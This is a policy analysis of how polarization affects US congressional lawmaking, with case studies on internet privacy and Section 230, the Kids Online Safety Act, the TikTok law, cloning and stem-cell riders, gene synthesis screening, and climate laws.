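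When a majority passes a law alone, the law tends to be less stable. Curry and Lee list seven such cases from 2009 to 2025, counting a batch of 14 measures that canceled agency rules as one case. All passed while one party controlled Congress and the presidency, and at least half led to lasting efforts at repeal. In 2025, for example, Republicans cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats had passed three years earlier. Six of the seven cases relied on procedures that avoid the filibuster. The exception was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Democrats passed with 59 Senate seats and the help of a few Republicans.

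### How all the counts can be right

The same record can support both sides. Suppose an earlier Congress faces 20 major issues and resolves 14 in separate 10-page laws. A later Congress also resolves 14, but it faces 40 issues and puts its solutions into two 200-page laws.

| | Earlier Congress | Later Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Major issues | 20 | 40 |
| Issues resolved | 14 | 14 |
| Laws passed | 14 | 2 |
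| Pages of law | 140 | 400 |
| Share of issues unresolved | 30% | 65% |

Both Congresses resolve the same number of issues, but the number of laws falls by 86 percent, the number of pages nearly triples, and the share of issues left unresolved more than doubles. Whether the later Congress has performed worse depends on whether the 20 extra issues needed legislation. Fast technological change is one reason to expect more issues that do, so a legislature that keeps resolving the same number can fall further behind each year.

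The findings on Congress's output are compatible. Congress passes fewer but longer laws, and through 2008 the important regulatory ones contained more commands. It also leaves a larger share of prominent issues unresolved. Curry and Lee's figures are consistent with Binder's on this point, because they also show about half of the majority's priorities failing. Curry and Lee disagree with Binder mainly about whether passing the other half is impressive.

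### What would settle the dispute

Most of these results are correlations over time. Binder's series covers only 33 Congresses, and during those years polarization rose along with other things that could also keep laws from passing, such as closer competition for control of Congress and more frequent divided government. The usual measure of polarization also can't separate real disagreement over policy from members simply siding with their party, as Binder acknowledges.

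None of the studies isolates technology, and the averages may not apply to it. Binder's review cites work by the political scientist John Lapinski in which polarization appeared to reduce lawmaking in some policy areas but not others, without a clear reason. Deadlines may be part of the explanation. The review also describes research by Scott Adler and John Wilkerson, who found more bipartisanship than expected where laws expire and Congress has to renew them. The states show a similar pattern. In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, a researcher said that divided control does not make late budgets more likely in states where a late budget shuts down the government. Congress renewed its surveillance law twice in April 2026 because the powers were about to lapse, but a law with no expiry date can become outdated without Congress ever having to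 vote on it.

Anyone arguing that polarization has crippled Congress would need a list of issues that doesn't depend on newspaper coverage. They would also have to show that Congress used to resolve similarly difficult problems, and that its recent failures happened at veto points where the parties split.

Those who think Congress still works would need to show that its success rate on equally ambitious priorities has not fallen since the 1980s, and that its laws address the problem even after the majority has made concessions. They would also have to separate new policy from the routine renewals and spending that account for many of the pages Congress enacts.

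For technology, the most useful measure would be the time between clear evidence of a harm and a federal law that addresses it, compared across periods of low and high polarization.

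## Congress on the internet and privacy

Congress has sometimes passed a law within months of seeing evidence of harm on the internet, and sometimes failed to pass one for more than 25 years. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, reported that 89 percent of the children's websites in its survey collected personal information from children. Congress passed a children's privacy law that October. In May 2000 the FTC asked for a privacy law covering consumer websites generally, which Congress still hasn't passed.

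### The laws of the 1990s

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act governs who is liable for what people post online. In 1995 a New York court allowed an investment firm to sue Prodigy, an early online service, over a user's post, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a rival that didn't review posts, had escaped liability in a similar case four years earlier, so companies had a reason not to moderate. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to change this, and the House adopted it by 420 to 4 in August 1995. It became law in February 1996 as part of an overhaul of telecommunications law, which passed the House by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5.

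Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what someone else posts, and a website isn't liable for removing posts in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright are exceptions. Other parts of the act banned indecent material online where children might see it, but the Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in 1997. In *The Governance of American Innovation*, Graves attributes the act's original version to a moral panic and cites it as a case of Congress overreaching in a crisis.

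The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, whose first version passed the Senate by 99 to 0, set a different rule for copyright. A website keeps its protection from copyright suits only if, among other conditions, it promptly removes infringing material when the owner complains. If a user posts a pirated film and a false accusation against a neighbor, and both victims complain, the site has to remove the film to stay protected but can leave the accusation up. The act also banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works but let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, so the ban can change without a new statute.

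The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act passed in the same month, as part of a large spending bill. It requires sites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The FTC writes the detailed rules and revised them in 2013 and 2025. But Congress put the age limit in the statute, so the FTC can't extend the protection to teenagers.

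Congress passed the two 1998 laws under divided government, in the same month that the House opened its impeachment inquiry into President Clinton. The parties were hostile to each other but had not yet divided over internet policy, and the companies that would later have the most to lose from regulation were small or did not exist.

Section 230 has been much harder to change than to pass. Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, when it removed some protection from sites that facilitate sex trafficking. The House passed the change 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. The Internet Association, then the main lobby for the large platforms, had endorsed the Senate bill after its sponsors softened the text.

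Broader changes to Section 230 have failed, although Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal in 2020. Many Republicans think platforms remove too much, and many Democrats think they remove too little, so the two sides would replace the law with opposite rules. This resembles a law stuck in the gridlock interval, except that both sides say they dislike the existing law. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and left Section 230 unchanged.

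### The search for a general privacy law

Congress has regulated privacy by sector, with separate laws for children, banks and health care. In May 2002 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a broader internet bill that would have overridden state laws and let people sue over misuse of sensitive data, but it never got a floor vote. In 2012 Barack Obama's administration proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights," which also failed. When Congress did act on internet privacy in 2017, it canceled a rule that would have restricted how broadband companies use customers' data. Republicans used a procedure that avoids the filibuster and passed the measure 50 to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 205 in the House, with no Democrats in favor.

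Congress has come closest to passing a general privacy law with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, describes how the senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee tried to negotiate a joint bill. Three agreed, but the fourth, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, with both no votes coming from California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and also a California Democrat, declined to bring it to the floor because it would have displaced part of California's privacy law.

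In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, wrote a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. A House subcommittee approved it on May 23. Some Republicans objected to a section barring discrimination in the use of personal data, so McMorris Rodgers dropped it, and many Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting individuals sue. House Republican leaders indicated they wouldn't schedule the bill, and the full committee's markup, planned for June 27, never took place.

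House Republicans then wrote the SECURE Data Act without the Democrats, introduced it on April 21, 2026, and held a subcommittee hearing on it in June. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in late August. In September, the head of a privacy professionals' association called the chance of a general privacy law before the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026).

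The 2026 bill is weaker than its predecessors in several ways. The earlier bills limited companies to the data they needed to provide a product or for other listed uses. The new one limits them to data relevant to the purposes they disclose. A weather app that needs only a city to give a forecast could therefore collect more by naming more purposes in its privacy policy. Users could still opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. The bill overrides state laws on the subjects it covers and does not let individuals sue over violations.

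### How partisan the two main disputes are

Most of the disagreement is over preemption and private lawsuits. In 2019, Kerry called these "endgame" issues, which are easy to draft but depend on political choices once negotiators have settled the rest. Kerry has long proposed a trade in which companies would get a single national law and individuals would get strong protections and some right to sue. The 2022 and 2024 bills both attempted that trade.

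The right to sue raises the likely cost of a violation because it lets millions of users sue together. Without it, a company answers only to the FTC and state attorneys general, who can take on few cases. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over face recognition under an Illinois law that lets individuals sue.

Democrats generally want a federal minimum that states can exceed and private lawsuits, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reported, while Republicans want one national standard that officials enforce. Quinlan describes a pronounced party divide at the June hearing. But in 2022 a large House committee voted 53–2 for a bill that compromised on both points, partly preempting state law and allowing private suits with limits on their scope and procedure.

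Members' positions on preemption also depend on their states' privacy laws. The same bill would add protections for the constituents of a Democrat whose state has no privacy law but weaken existing protections for a California Democrat's constituents. Party doesn't determine the positions of state officials either. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it was at least as strong as Colorado's.

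Delay has made the compromise harder. In July 2022 only five states had general privacy laws. By May 2026 at least 20 did, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026), so many more members would have to vote to override a law at home. A larger patchwork of state laws should also make a national standard more valuable to companies, and their allies more willing to accept stronger protections in exchange. But the Republicans' 2026 bill offers weaker protections than the 2022 bill did. Kerry reads it as an opening position. He thought a change in control of Congress might push the parties toward a deal after the November election, but noted that similar incentives had not produced one in 2022 or 2024.

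### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, has had broader support than any of the privacy bills. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in 2022. It would let children and parents turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in their design to reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders, drug abuse and sexual abuse.

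The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its details problematic, and the House never voted on it in that Congress, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, a package that included a version of KOSA without the duty of care. No Democrat on the committee voted for it. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a new text, which they announced on June 22, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House passed it 267 to 117 a week later, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The new text still had no duty of care, and Blackburn and Blumenthal called the bill "dead on arrival".

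The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version by voice vote on August 5. Shortly before the fall recess, Blumenthal asked the whole Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Republican Rand Paul objected. By October 9, neither version had become law and the chambers remained divided, with members of each describing the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

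Paul's objection blocked only the faster procedure. John Thune, the majority leader, could still have scheduled a cloture vote, as Chuck Schumer did in 2024, when senators voted 86 to 1 to advance the bill. But the cloture process takes days of floor time, and CT Mirror (2026) noted in August that Congress had only a few weeks in session before the election and faced a government funding deadline at the end of September.

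The duty of care has supporters in both parties, including Cruz and many Democrats. Its opponents include House Republicans, civil liberties groups and some LGBTQ+ advocates. They fear that platforms would remove lawful speech or check everyone's age to avoid being sued. Blumenthal replies that the duty covers design and wouldn't let officials sue over content. That distinction is hard to apply to a recommendation system, because changing its design also changes which posts people see. Some members may therefore oppose the duty because they expect courts to strike it down, as the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules of 1996.

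On March 5, 2026, the Senate passed a bill by unanimous consent that would extend the protections of the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House committee was considering its own version that day. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* reports that the Senate's vote surprised the committee's leaders, who pulled their bill because the two texts differed.

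### The TikTok law

Congress dealt with TikTok much faster. Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use the video app's owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. A bill introduced on March 5, 2024, required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 on March 13.

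Cantwell, whose Senate committee would have handled the bill, had not committed to advancing it. House leaders gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok, which won Cantwell's support, and put the revised text in a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House approved the part containing the TikTok provision by 360 to 58, the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on April 24, 50 days after the bill was introduced. Trump had already tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but courts stopped him.

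The same package barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House had approved that measure 414 to 0. It covers only sales to those buyers, so a broker can sell the same records to a domestic advertiser without breaking it.

Under the TikTok law, a company that kept distributing the app could owe $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified that a sale was under way. Trump made no such certification, and he prolonged the delay with four more orders that year. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in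 February after the attorney general assured them that they wouldn't face penalties.

In January 2026, a year after the law's original deadline, TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture led by American investors. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. It is debatable whether the sale complied, because the law forbids ByteDance and the venture to cooperate on running such an algorithm. But the law leaves that decision to the president.

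The law eventually changed who owned the app. But only the attorney general could enforce it, and nobody else had a clear way to make the companies obey during the delay. This is one practical argument for including a private right of action, or at least state enforcement, in a law that a later president may dislike.

### What the successful laws have in common

The laws Congress passed tend to address a narrow harm, to protect children or national security, and to have been enacted as part of a larger bill. Three of the six laws below have all three features.

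| Law | Narrow harm | Children or national security | Inside a larger bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | No | Partly | Yes |
| Copyright act (1998) | Yes | No | No |
| Children's privacy (1998) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex-trafficking amendment (2018) | Yes | Partly | No |
| TikTok law (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data broker law (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The copyright act is a counterexample, since it was a separate bill that had nothing to do with children or security. It passed because film and music companies got stronger protection, internet providers got a shield from lawsuits, and both sides preferred the bargain to the existing law.

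KOSA is a child-protection bill that won 91 votes in the Senate, but it has not become law. A must-pass bill is not always available either. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin filed other child-safety measures as amendments to the annual defense bill. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) noted that the Senate would still have to select and adopt them, and reported broad interest in both parties but little agreement on a workable compromise.

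Who has to bear an open-ended cost seems to matter more. The TikTok law fell mainly on one foreign owner, and TikTok's American competitors stood to gain. Section 230 and the copyright act reduced companies' liability. KOSA's duty of care and a private right to sue over privacy would expose the largest American technology companies to lawsuits whose total cost nobody can estimate. The 1998 children's privacy law imposed duties on American companies, but those duties covered only young children, and the law left enforcement to officials.

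### Polarization, lobbying and leaders

The Congress of 2023–24 passed the TikTok law in 50 days, abandoned the privacy bill before a full committee vote, and never enacted KOSA, although the Senate had passed it almost unanimously. The parties were equally far apart each time, so polarization alone can't explain why one bill became law and the others didn't.

Members of Congress also stopped bills backed by their own party colleagues, which counts against a simple story of party conflict. Pelosi stopped a bill that Pallone, a fellow Democrat, had sponsored. Johnson and other Republican leaders warned McMorris Rodgers, a Republican chair, not to proceed in 2024, and Johnson kept KOSA from a House vote although one of its two authors was a Republican. In 2026, Paul objected to a bill from Blackburn, a fellow Republican. None of these bills failed because the minority party filibustered it.

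According to Graves, power has shifted since the 1970s from committees to party leaders, who now influence who chairs a committee, what reaches the floor and what goes into the large year-end bills. A 53–2 committee vote is therefore weak evidence that a bill will pass. Polarization probably contributed to the shift, because members of a united party have more reason to give their leaders control.

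The effect of lobbying is harder to judge, because companies that want no law benefit from inaction whatever its cause. When the 2024 markup collapsed, the Democratic cosponsor Jan Schakowsky said that Republican leaders "did the bidding of Big Tech". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, attributed the collapse to concerns about the bill's contents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met Thune at the Capitol in March 2026, which shows that he had access to Thune but not that he influenced him. Technology companies also do not always want the same thing. Microsoft and X endorsed KOSA, while a trade group that represents Meta and Google opposed it.

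The strongest evidence that lobbying works is that the 2018 amendment to Section 230 advanced after the platforms' main lobby accepted it. But lobbying has limits. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress to oppose a bill, and the House passed it within a week. Companies seem to do best when they support an objection that some members already have, such as California members' defense of their state's law or conservatives' dislike of private lawsuits.

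Party conflict explains the stalemate over Section 230 and the one-party privacy bill of 2026 fairly well. Individual leaders and disputes within the parties better explain why KOSA and the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 stalled, and industry opposition made it easier for leaders to refuse them. Polarization still made those refusals harder to overcome. A Speaker with a slim majority avoids bills that split it, and a Senate that spends most of its floor time on party-line votes has little time left for a bill that nearly everyone supports.

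## Congress on biotechnology and climate

Few members of Congress defend the misuse of personal data, so the privacy bills failed over terms such as preemption and private lawsuits. Some disputes over biotechnology and climate have been about goals, including whether it is wrong to destroy a human embryo and whether the federal government should limit carbon dioxide at all. The record only partly fits one plausible account of how this difference affects legislation. In that account, when the parties disagree about the goal, one passes a law alone and the other reverses it, but when they disagree only about the means, the law comes late and lasts.

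### Cloning and stem cells

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to allow cloned babies. But the first step in cloning, putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg with its own nucleus removed, can also produce an embryo for research, and members disagreed about whether to allow that.

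The House voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban human cloning, both to produce a child and for research, with up to ten years in prison for violators. It had first rejected, by 249 to 178, a substitute that would have banned only the first use. It passed the broad ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. In the Senate, Republican Sam Brownback and Democrat Mary Landrieu sponsored a similar ban, while Democrat Dianne Feinstein and Republican Orrin Hatch wanted to allow the research. Neither side had 60 votes, and neither bill passed.

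In 2007 a Democratic House rejected a ban on implanting cloned embryos by 213 votes to 204. Opponents of embryo research thought the ban was worse than no law, because it would have let scientists create cloned embryos but forbidden anyone to bring them to term. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a human being, although nearly every member of Congress says they oppose it.

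Stem cells divided Congress in a similar way, but supporters of the research had majorities. In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, and the process destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines. A bill to extend funding to lines from surplus embryos at fertility clinics passed the House by 238 to 194 in 2005 and the Senate by 63 to 37 in July 2006. Fifty House Republicans and 19 Republican senators voted for it. Bush rejected it with the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell 51 votes short of overriding him. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and Bush vetoed that too. Barack Obama lifted the limit by executive order in March 2009.

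The stem cell bills failed because the president opposed them and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override his veto. Polarization is a poor explanation, since the parties still overlapped on this issue.

### The genetic discrimination law

A genetic test can reveal a raised risk of disease decades before symptoms appear, but people who fear losing a job or insurance may refuse to take one. Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative, introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in 1995. The Senate passed versions by 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but Republican-led House committees sent neither to the floor. Employers' groups opposed the bill because they expected it to lead to lawsuits.

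The House passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act by 420 to 3 in April 2007, after Democrats won control of the chamber. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator, held the bill up for about a year, until negotiators added wording to keep employers from being sued under its employment rules for violations by their health plans. In 2008 the Senate passed it by 95 to 0 and the House by 414 to 1, and Bush signed it that May.

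The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums or deny coverage, and forbids employers with at least 15 workers to use it in hiring, firing or promotion. Workers can sue, but even the largest employers pay at most $300,000 per person in compensatory and punitive damages. The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so federal law lets a life insurer turn down a woman because she carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer.

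The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act has survived at least one serious challenge. In 2017 a House committee voted 22 to 17, along party lines, for a bill that would have let employers charge workers more for health coverage if they withheld genetic information from a workplace wellness program. The full House never voted on it.

### Spending riders as policy

Congress has never passed a general law on biotechnology, and since 1986 agencies have regulated the field mostly under older statutes. On two of the most contested questions, Congress has instead set policy through riders, which are provisions in spending laws that restrict what an agency may do with its money. A rider normally expires with the funding, so Congress has to renew it each year.

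The older of the two is the Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after two Republican representatives, which Congress first passed in January 1996. It bars the health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys them. The rider doesn't restrict private or state money, so it didn't affect how California spent the $3 billion its voters approved for stem cell research in 2004.

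The wording also left room for interpretation. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that the department could fund stem cell research if someone else had paid to destroy the embryo, because the cells themselves are not embryos. A federal judge rejected that reading in 2010 and briefly halted the funding, but an appeals court restored it in 2011. Congress could have ended the dispute by changing a few words, but it kept renewing the old text.

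The second rider, from December 2015, blocks clinical trials of heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person could pass on. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with heritable changes, and treats such an application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and the trial can't lawfully begin, even if it is privately funded.

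The rider on the FDA's paperwork thus effectively bans clinical use nationwide, but not privately funded laboratory research. It also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Britain legalized in 2015 to prevent certain inherited diseases. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee restored it within two weeks. A few months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of twins with edited genes.

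Riders last because they are harder to remove than to keep. Each year's bill usually starts from the previous year's text, and temporary funding laws carry existing restrictions forward. A member who wants to remove a rider has to start a fight that could delay the whole bill, and few would risk the agency's budget over one provision.

Appropriations riders are a crude form of regulation because they create no licensing system and no way to approve a safe use while forbidding a dangerous one. They also become outdated. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment predates the isolation of human embryonic stem cells, and its definition of an embryo fits poorly with the embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from stem cells. Congress could update the text at each annual renewal but has mostly copied it.

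### Gene synthesis screening in 2026

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could use it to build a dangerous virus. Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, but no federal statute requires this.

Congress has considered a screening requirement since at least 2023, when Democratic Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act (ProPublica, 2023). The bill went to a House health subcommittee three days later and did not advance. The main Senate bill is now the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce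 Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). A House bill on the same subject followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026).

A weaker bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has moved faster. The House passed it on July 20, 2026, without a recorded vote. The bill tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to improve screening methods and bring suppliers, universities and customers together to agree on best practices (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It authorizes $5 million a year for this work through 2031. The standards would be voluntary, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee presented the absence of "new federal mandates" as one of the bill's merits (*Chairman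 Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*).

The binding bills have support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a rare combination of national security concern in both parties and industry backing for mandatory rules, but still lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because competitors that don't screen avoid the cost. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

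The White House acted before Congress, issuing a policy on November 5, 2026 that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A startup with private investors, for example, can still order synthetic DNA from a company that does no screening. NTI wants Congress to combine the two binding bills and pass the combined bill early in 2027. The current Congress ends in January, so sponsors would then have to reintroduce the legislation.

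The delay seems to reflect a shortage of attention more than a party dispute. Screening is a minor issue, and in Binder's account such issues have few champions. It also competes for attention with many similar proposals. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, endorsed the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, but by August there were 32 bipartisan bills containing the commission's recommendations (NSCEB, 2026).

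Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill can solve that problem. The BIOSECURE Act restricts the use of federal money on equipment and services from certain foreign biotechnology companies. Congress left it out of the defense bill in 2024 but included it a year later. The House passed that defense bill 312 to 112, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), and it became law that December. Like the TikTok law, the act places much of its burden on Chinese companies.

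### From a unanimous resolution to a failed cap

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on the climate treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. Both senators who wanted to cut emissions and senators who doubted the need could vote for it. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds vote.

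Some Republicans still supported federal limits after that. In 2003 John McCain and Joe Lieberman, then a Democrat, proposed a cap-and-trade system, which the Senate rejected 55 to 43. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues allowances for that amount, each covering one ton. A power plant that can cut a ton for $10 will do so and sell its spare allowance to a plant that would have to pay $50 to make the same cut. The government issues fewer allowances each year, so total emissions fall, and the cheapest cuts tend to come first.

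The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The bill would have cut emissions from the covered industries to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. To win votes, its sponsors agreed to give away most of the early allowances, many of them to electric utilities.

Democrats and their allies had 60 Senate seats for part of that Congress, which in Jones's analysis should have been enough if they stayed united. But senators of both parties from states that produce coal or oil, or that rely on heavy industry, were reluctant. In April 2009 the Senate had also voted 67 to 31, with more than 20 Democrats in the majority, to keep cap-and-trade out of reconciliation, a procedure that would have allowed it to pass with a simple majority. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican negotiating a Senate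 version, withdrew in April 2010. Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up in July without holding a vote, and the administration turned to greenhouse gas rules under the existing Clean Air Act.

Polarization and regional interests both helped defeat the bill. With Republicans united against it, Democrats could lose almost none of their own members' votes, and the costs to coal and industrial states made some defections certain.

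### The refrigerant law of 2020

Congress did adopt a cap with tradable allowances for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some of them trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act requires a phased 85 percent cut in their production and consumption by 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues allowances to producers and importers, and companies can transfer them.

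John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, first introduced the bill in 2018, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, became his main partner. American chemical companies had invested in replacement refrigerants and wanted a predictable market for them, while equipment makers wanted to avoid different rules in each state. John Barrasso, the Republican chair of the Senate environment committee, objected until the sponsors agreed to limit state regulation of certain essential uses for at least five years. Congress then passed the bill as part of the year-end spending law, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020.

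The parties still disagreed about climate change. Many Republicans supported the bill to help American manufacturers, while Democrats supported it mainly to reduce warming. In September 2022 the Senate also approved the related international agreement 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. Six weeks earlier it had split exactly along party lines on the Inflation Reduction Act.

The 2025 law that cut back clean-energy credits did not change the refrigerant schedule, but the regulations around it have been less secure. That year the EPA proposed giving some industries more time to stop using the old gases in new equipment. It could do so because the statute behind the schedule sets the overall cap but leaves those deadlines to the agency.

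### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

Democrats had 50 senators in 2022 and the vice president's deciding vote, so they used reconciliation. Directly requiring utilities to use clean power would probably have broken the Byrd rule, so Democrats first designed a program that would pay utilities for adding clean power and charge those that fell behind. They dropped it in 2021 after Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to support it. The final act relied mainly on tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories. Its energy and climate spending was initially estimated at roughly $370 billion over ten years. It also put a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities, which the rules allowed because it raised revenue. The Senate passed the act 51 to 50 and the House 220 to 207, without any Republican votes.

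Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that the new investment would protect it, because much of the money went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the act's energy credits, but nearly all of them later voted for the law that cut those credits back. That law passed in July by 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House. It ended the credits for electric cars on September 30, 2025, instead of 2032. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027. The law also postponed the methane charge until 2034.

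The investment did help protect some of the credits. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept theirs into the 2030s, subject to new limits on foreign involvement, and the carbon capture credit survived. Curry and Lee report that Republicans phased out some incentives more slowly because of worries about companies and banks that had already committed money. They argue that the credits might have been better protected if Republicans had helped design them. That is possible, but it assumes that both parties would have supported some version of the credits.

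### Climate bills in the states

Martín Vilató (2022), in *The Effect of Party Polarization on Environmental Policy*, looked for a more general pattern in climate bills from state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. The main calculations cover about 1,270 bills. An algorithm called Wordfish placed each bill on a scale from anti- to pro-environmental according to how often it used particular words. It assumes that the expected number of times word j appears in bill i is:

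exp(aᵢ + wⱼ + bⱼtᵢ)

Here a adjusts for the bill's length and w for how common the word is, b is how strongly the word signals a position, and t is the bill's position. A phrase such as "carbon tax" has a high b, so a bill that uses it many times gets a high t. Martín Vilató measured polarization as the distance between the median Democrat and the median Republican in each state's lower house. A chamber counted as narrowly held if the parties' seat counts differed by less than 5 percent of all seats.

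Polarization alone had no clear relationship with whether a bill became law. The combination of polarization and a narrow majority did appear to matter. With controls for the state and the year, the estimated change in a bill's chance of passing in a narrowly held chamber is:

−0.101 − 0.045 × polarization

At the average polarization of 1.5, that is a drop of about 17 percentage points; the paper's text gives 15 percent. But the narrow majority accounts for about 10 of those points. The part that depends on polarization is not statistically significant in this version or in a second, which tries to isolate cause and effect by using each state's typical response to polarization in Congress. It is significant in a third version, which also adjusts for how close the elections were but uses only 855 bills.

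The study provides firmer evidence that polarization changes what legislators propose. In chambers that Democrats held narrowly, bills were half a standard deviation less pro-environmental at California's level of polarization, the highest in the country, than at Rhode Island's, the lowest. After Republicans took over a chamber whose earlier bills had been strongly pro-environmental, proposals shifted further in the other direction where polarization was higher. Martín Vilató calls this reversing legislation, but the calculation uses proposed bills, not repealed laws. Control never changed in about half the states during the decade, so there were few takeovers to study.

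The results are consistent with Jones on the importance of the majority's size, but they can't be applied directly to Congress because most state legislatures have no equivalent of the 60-vote filibuster.

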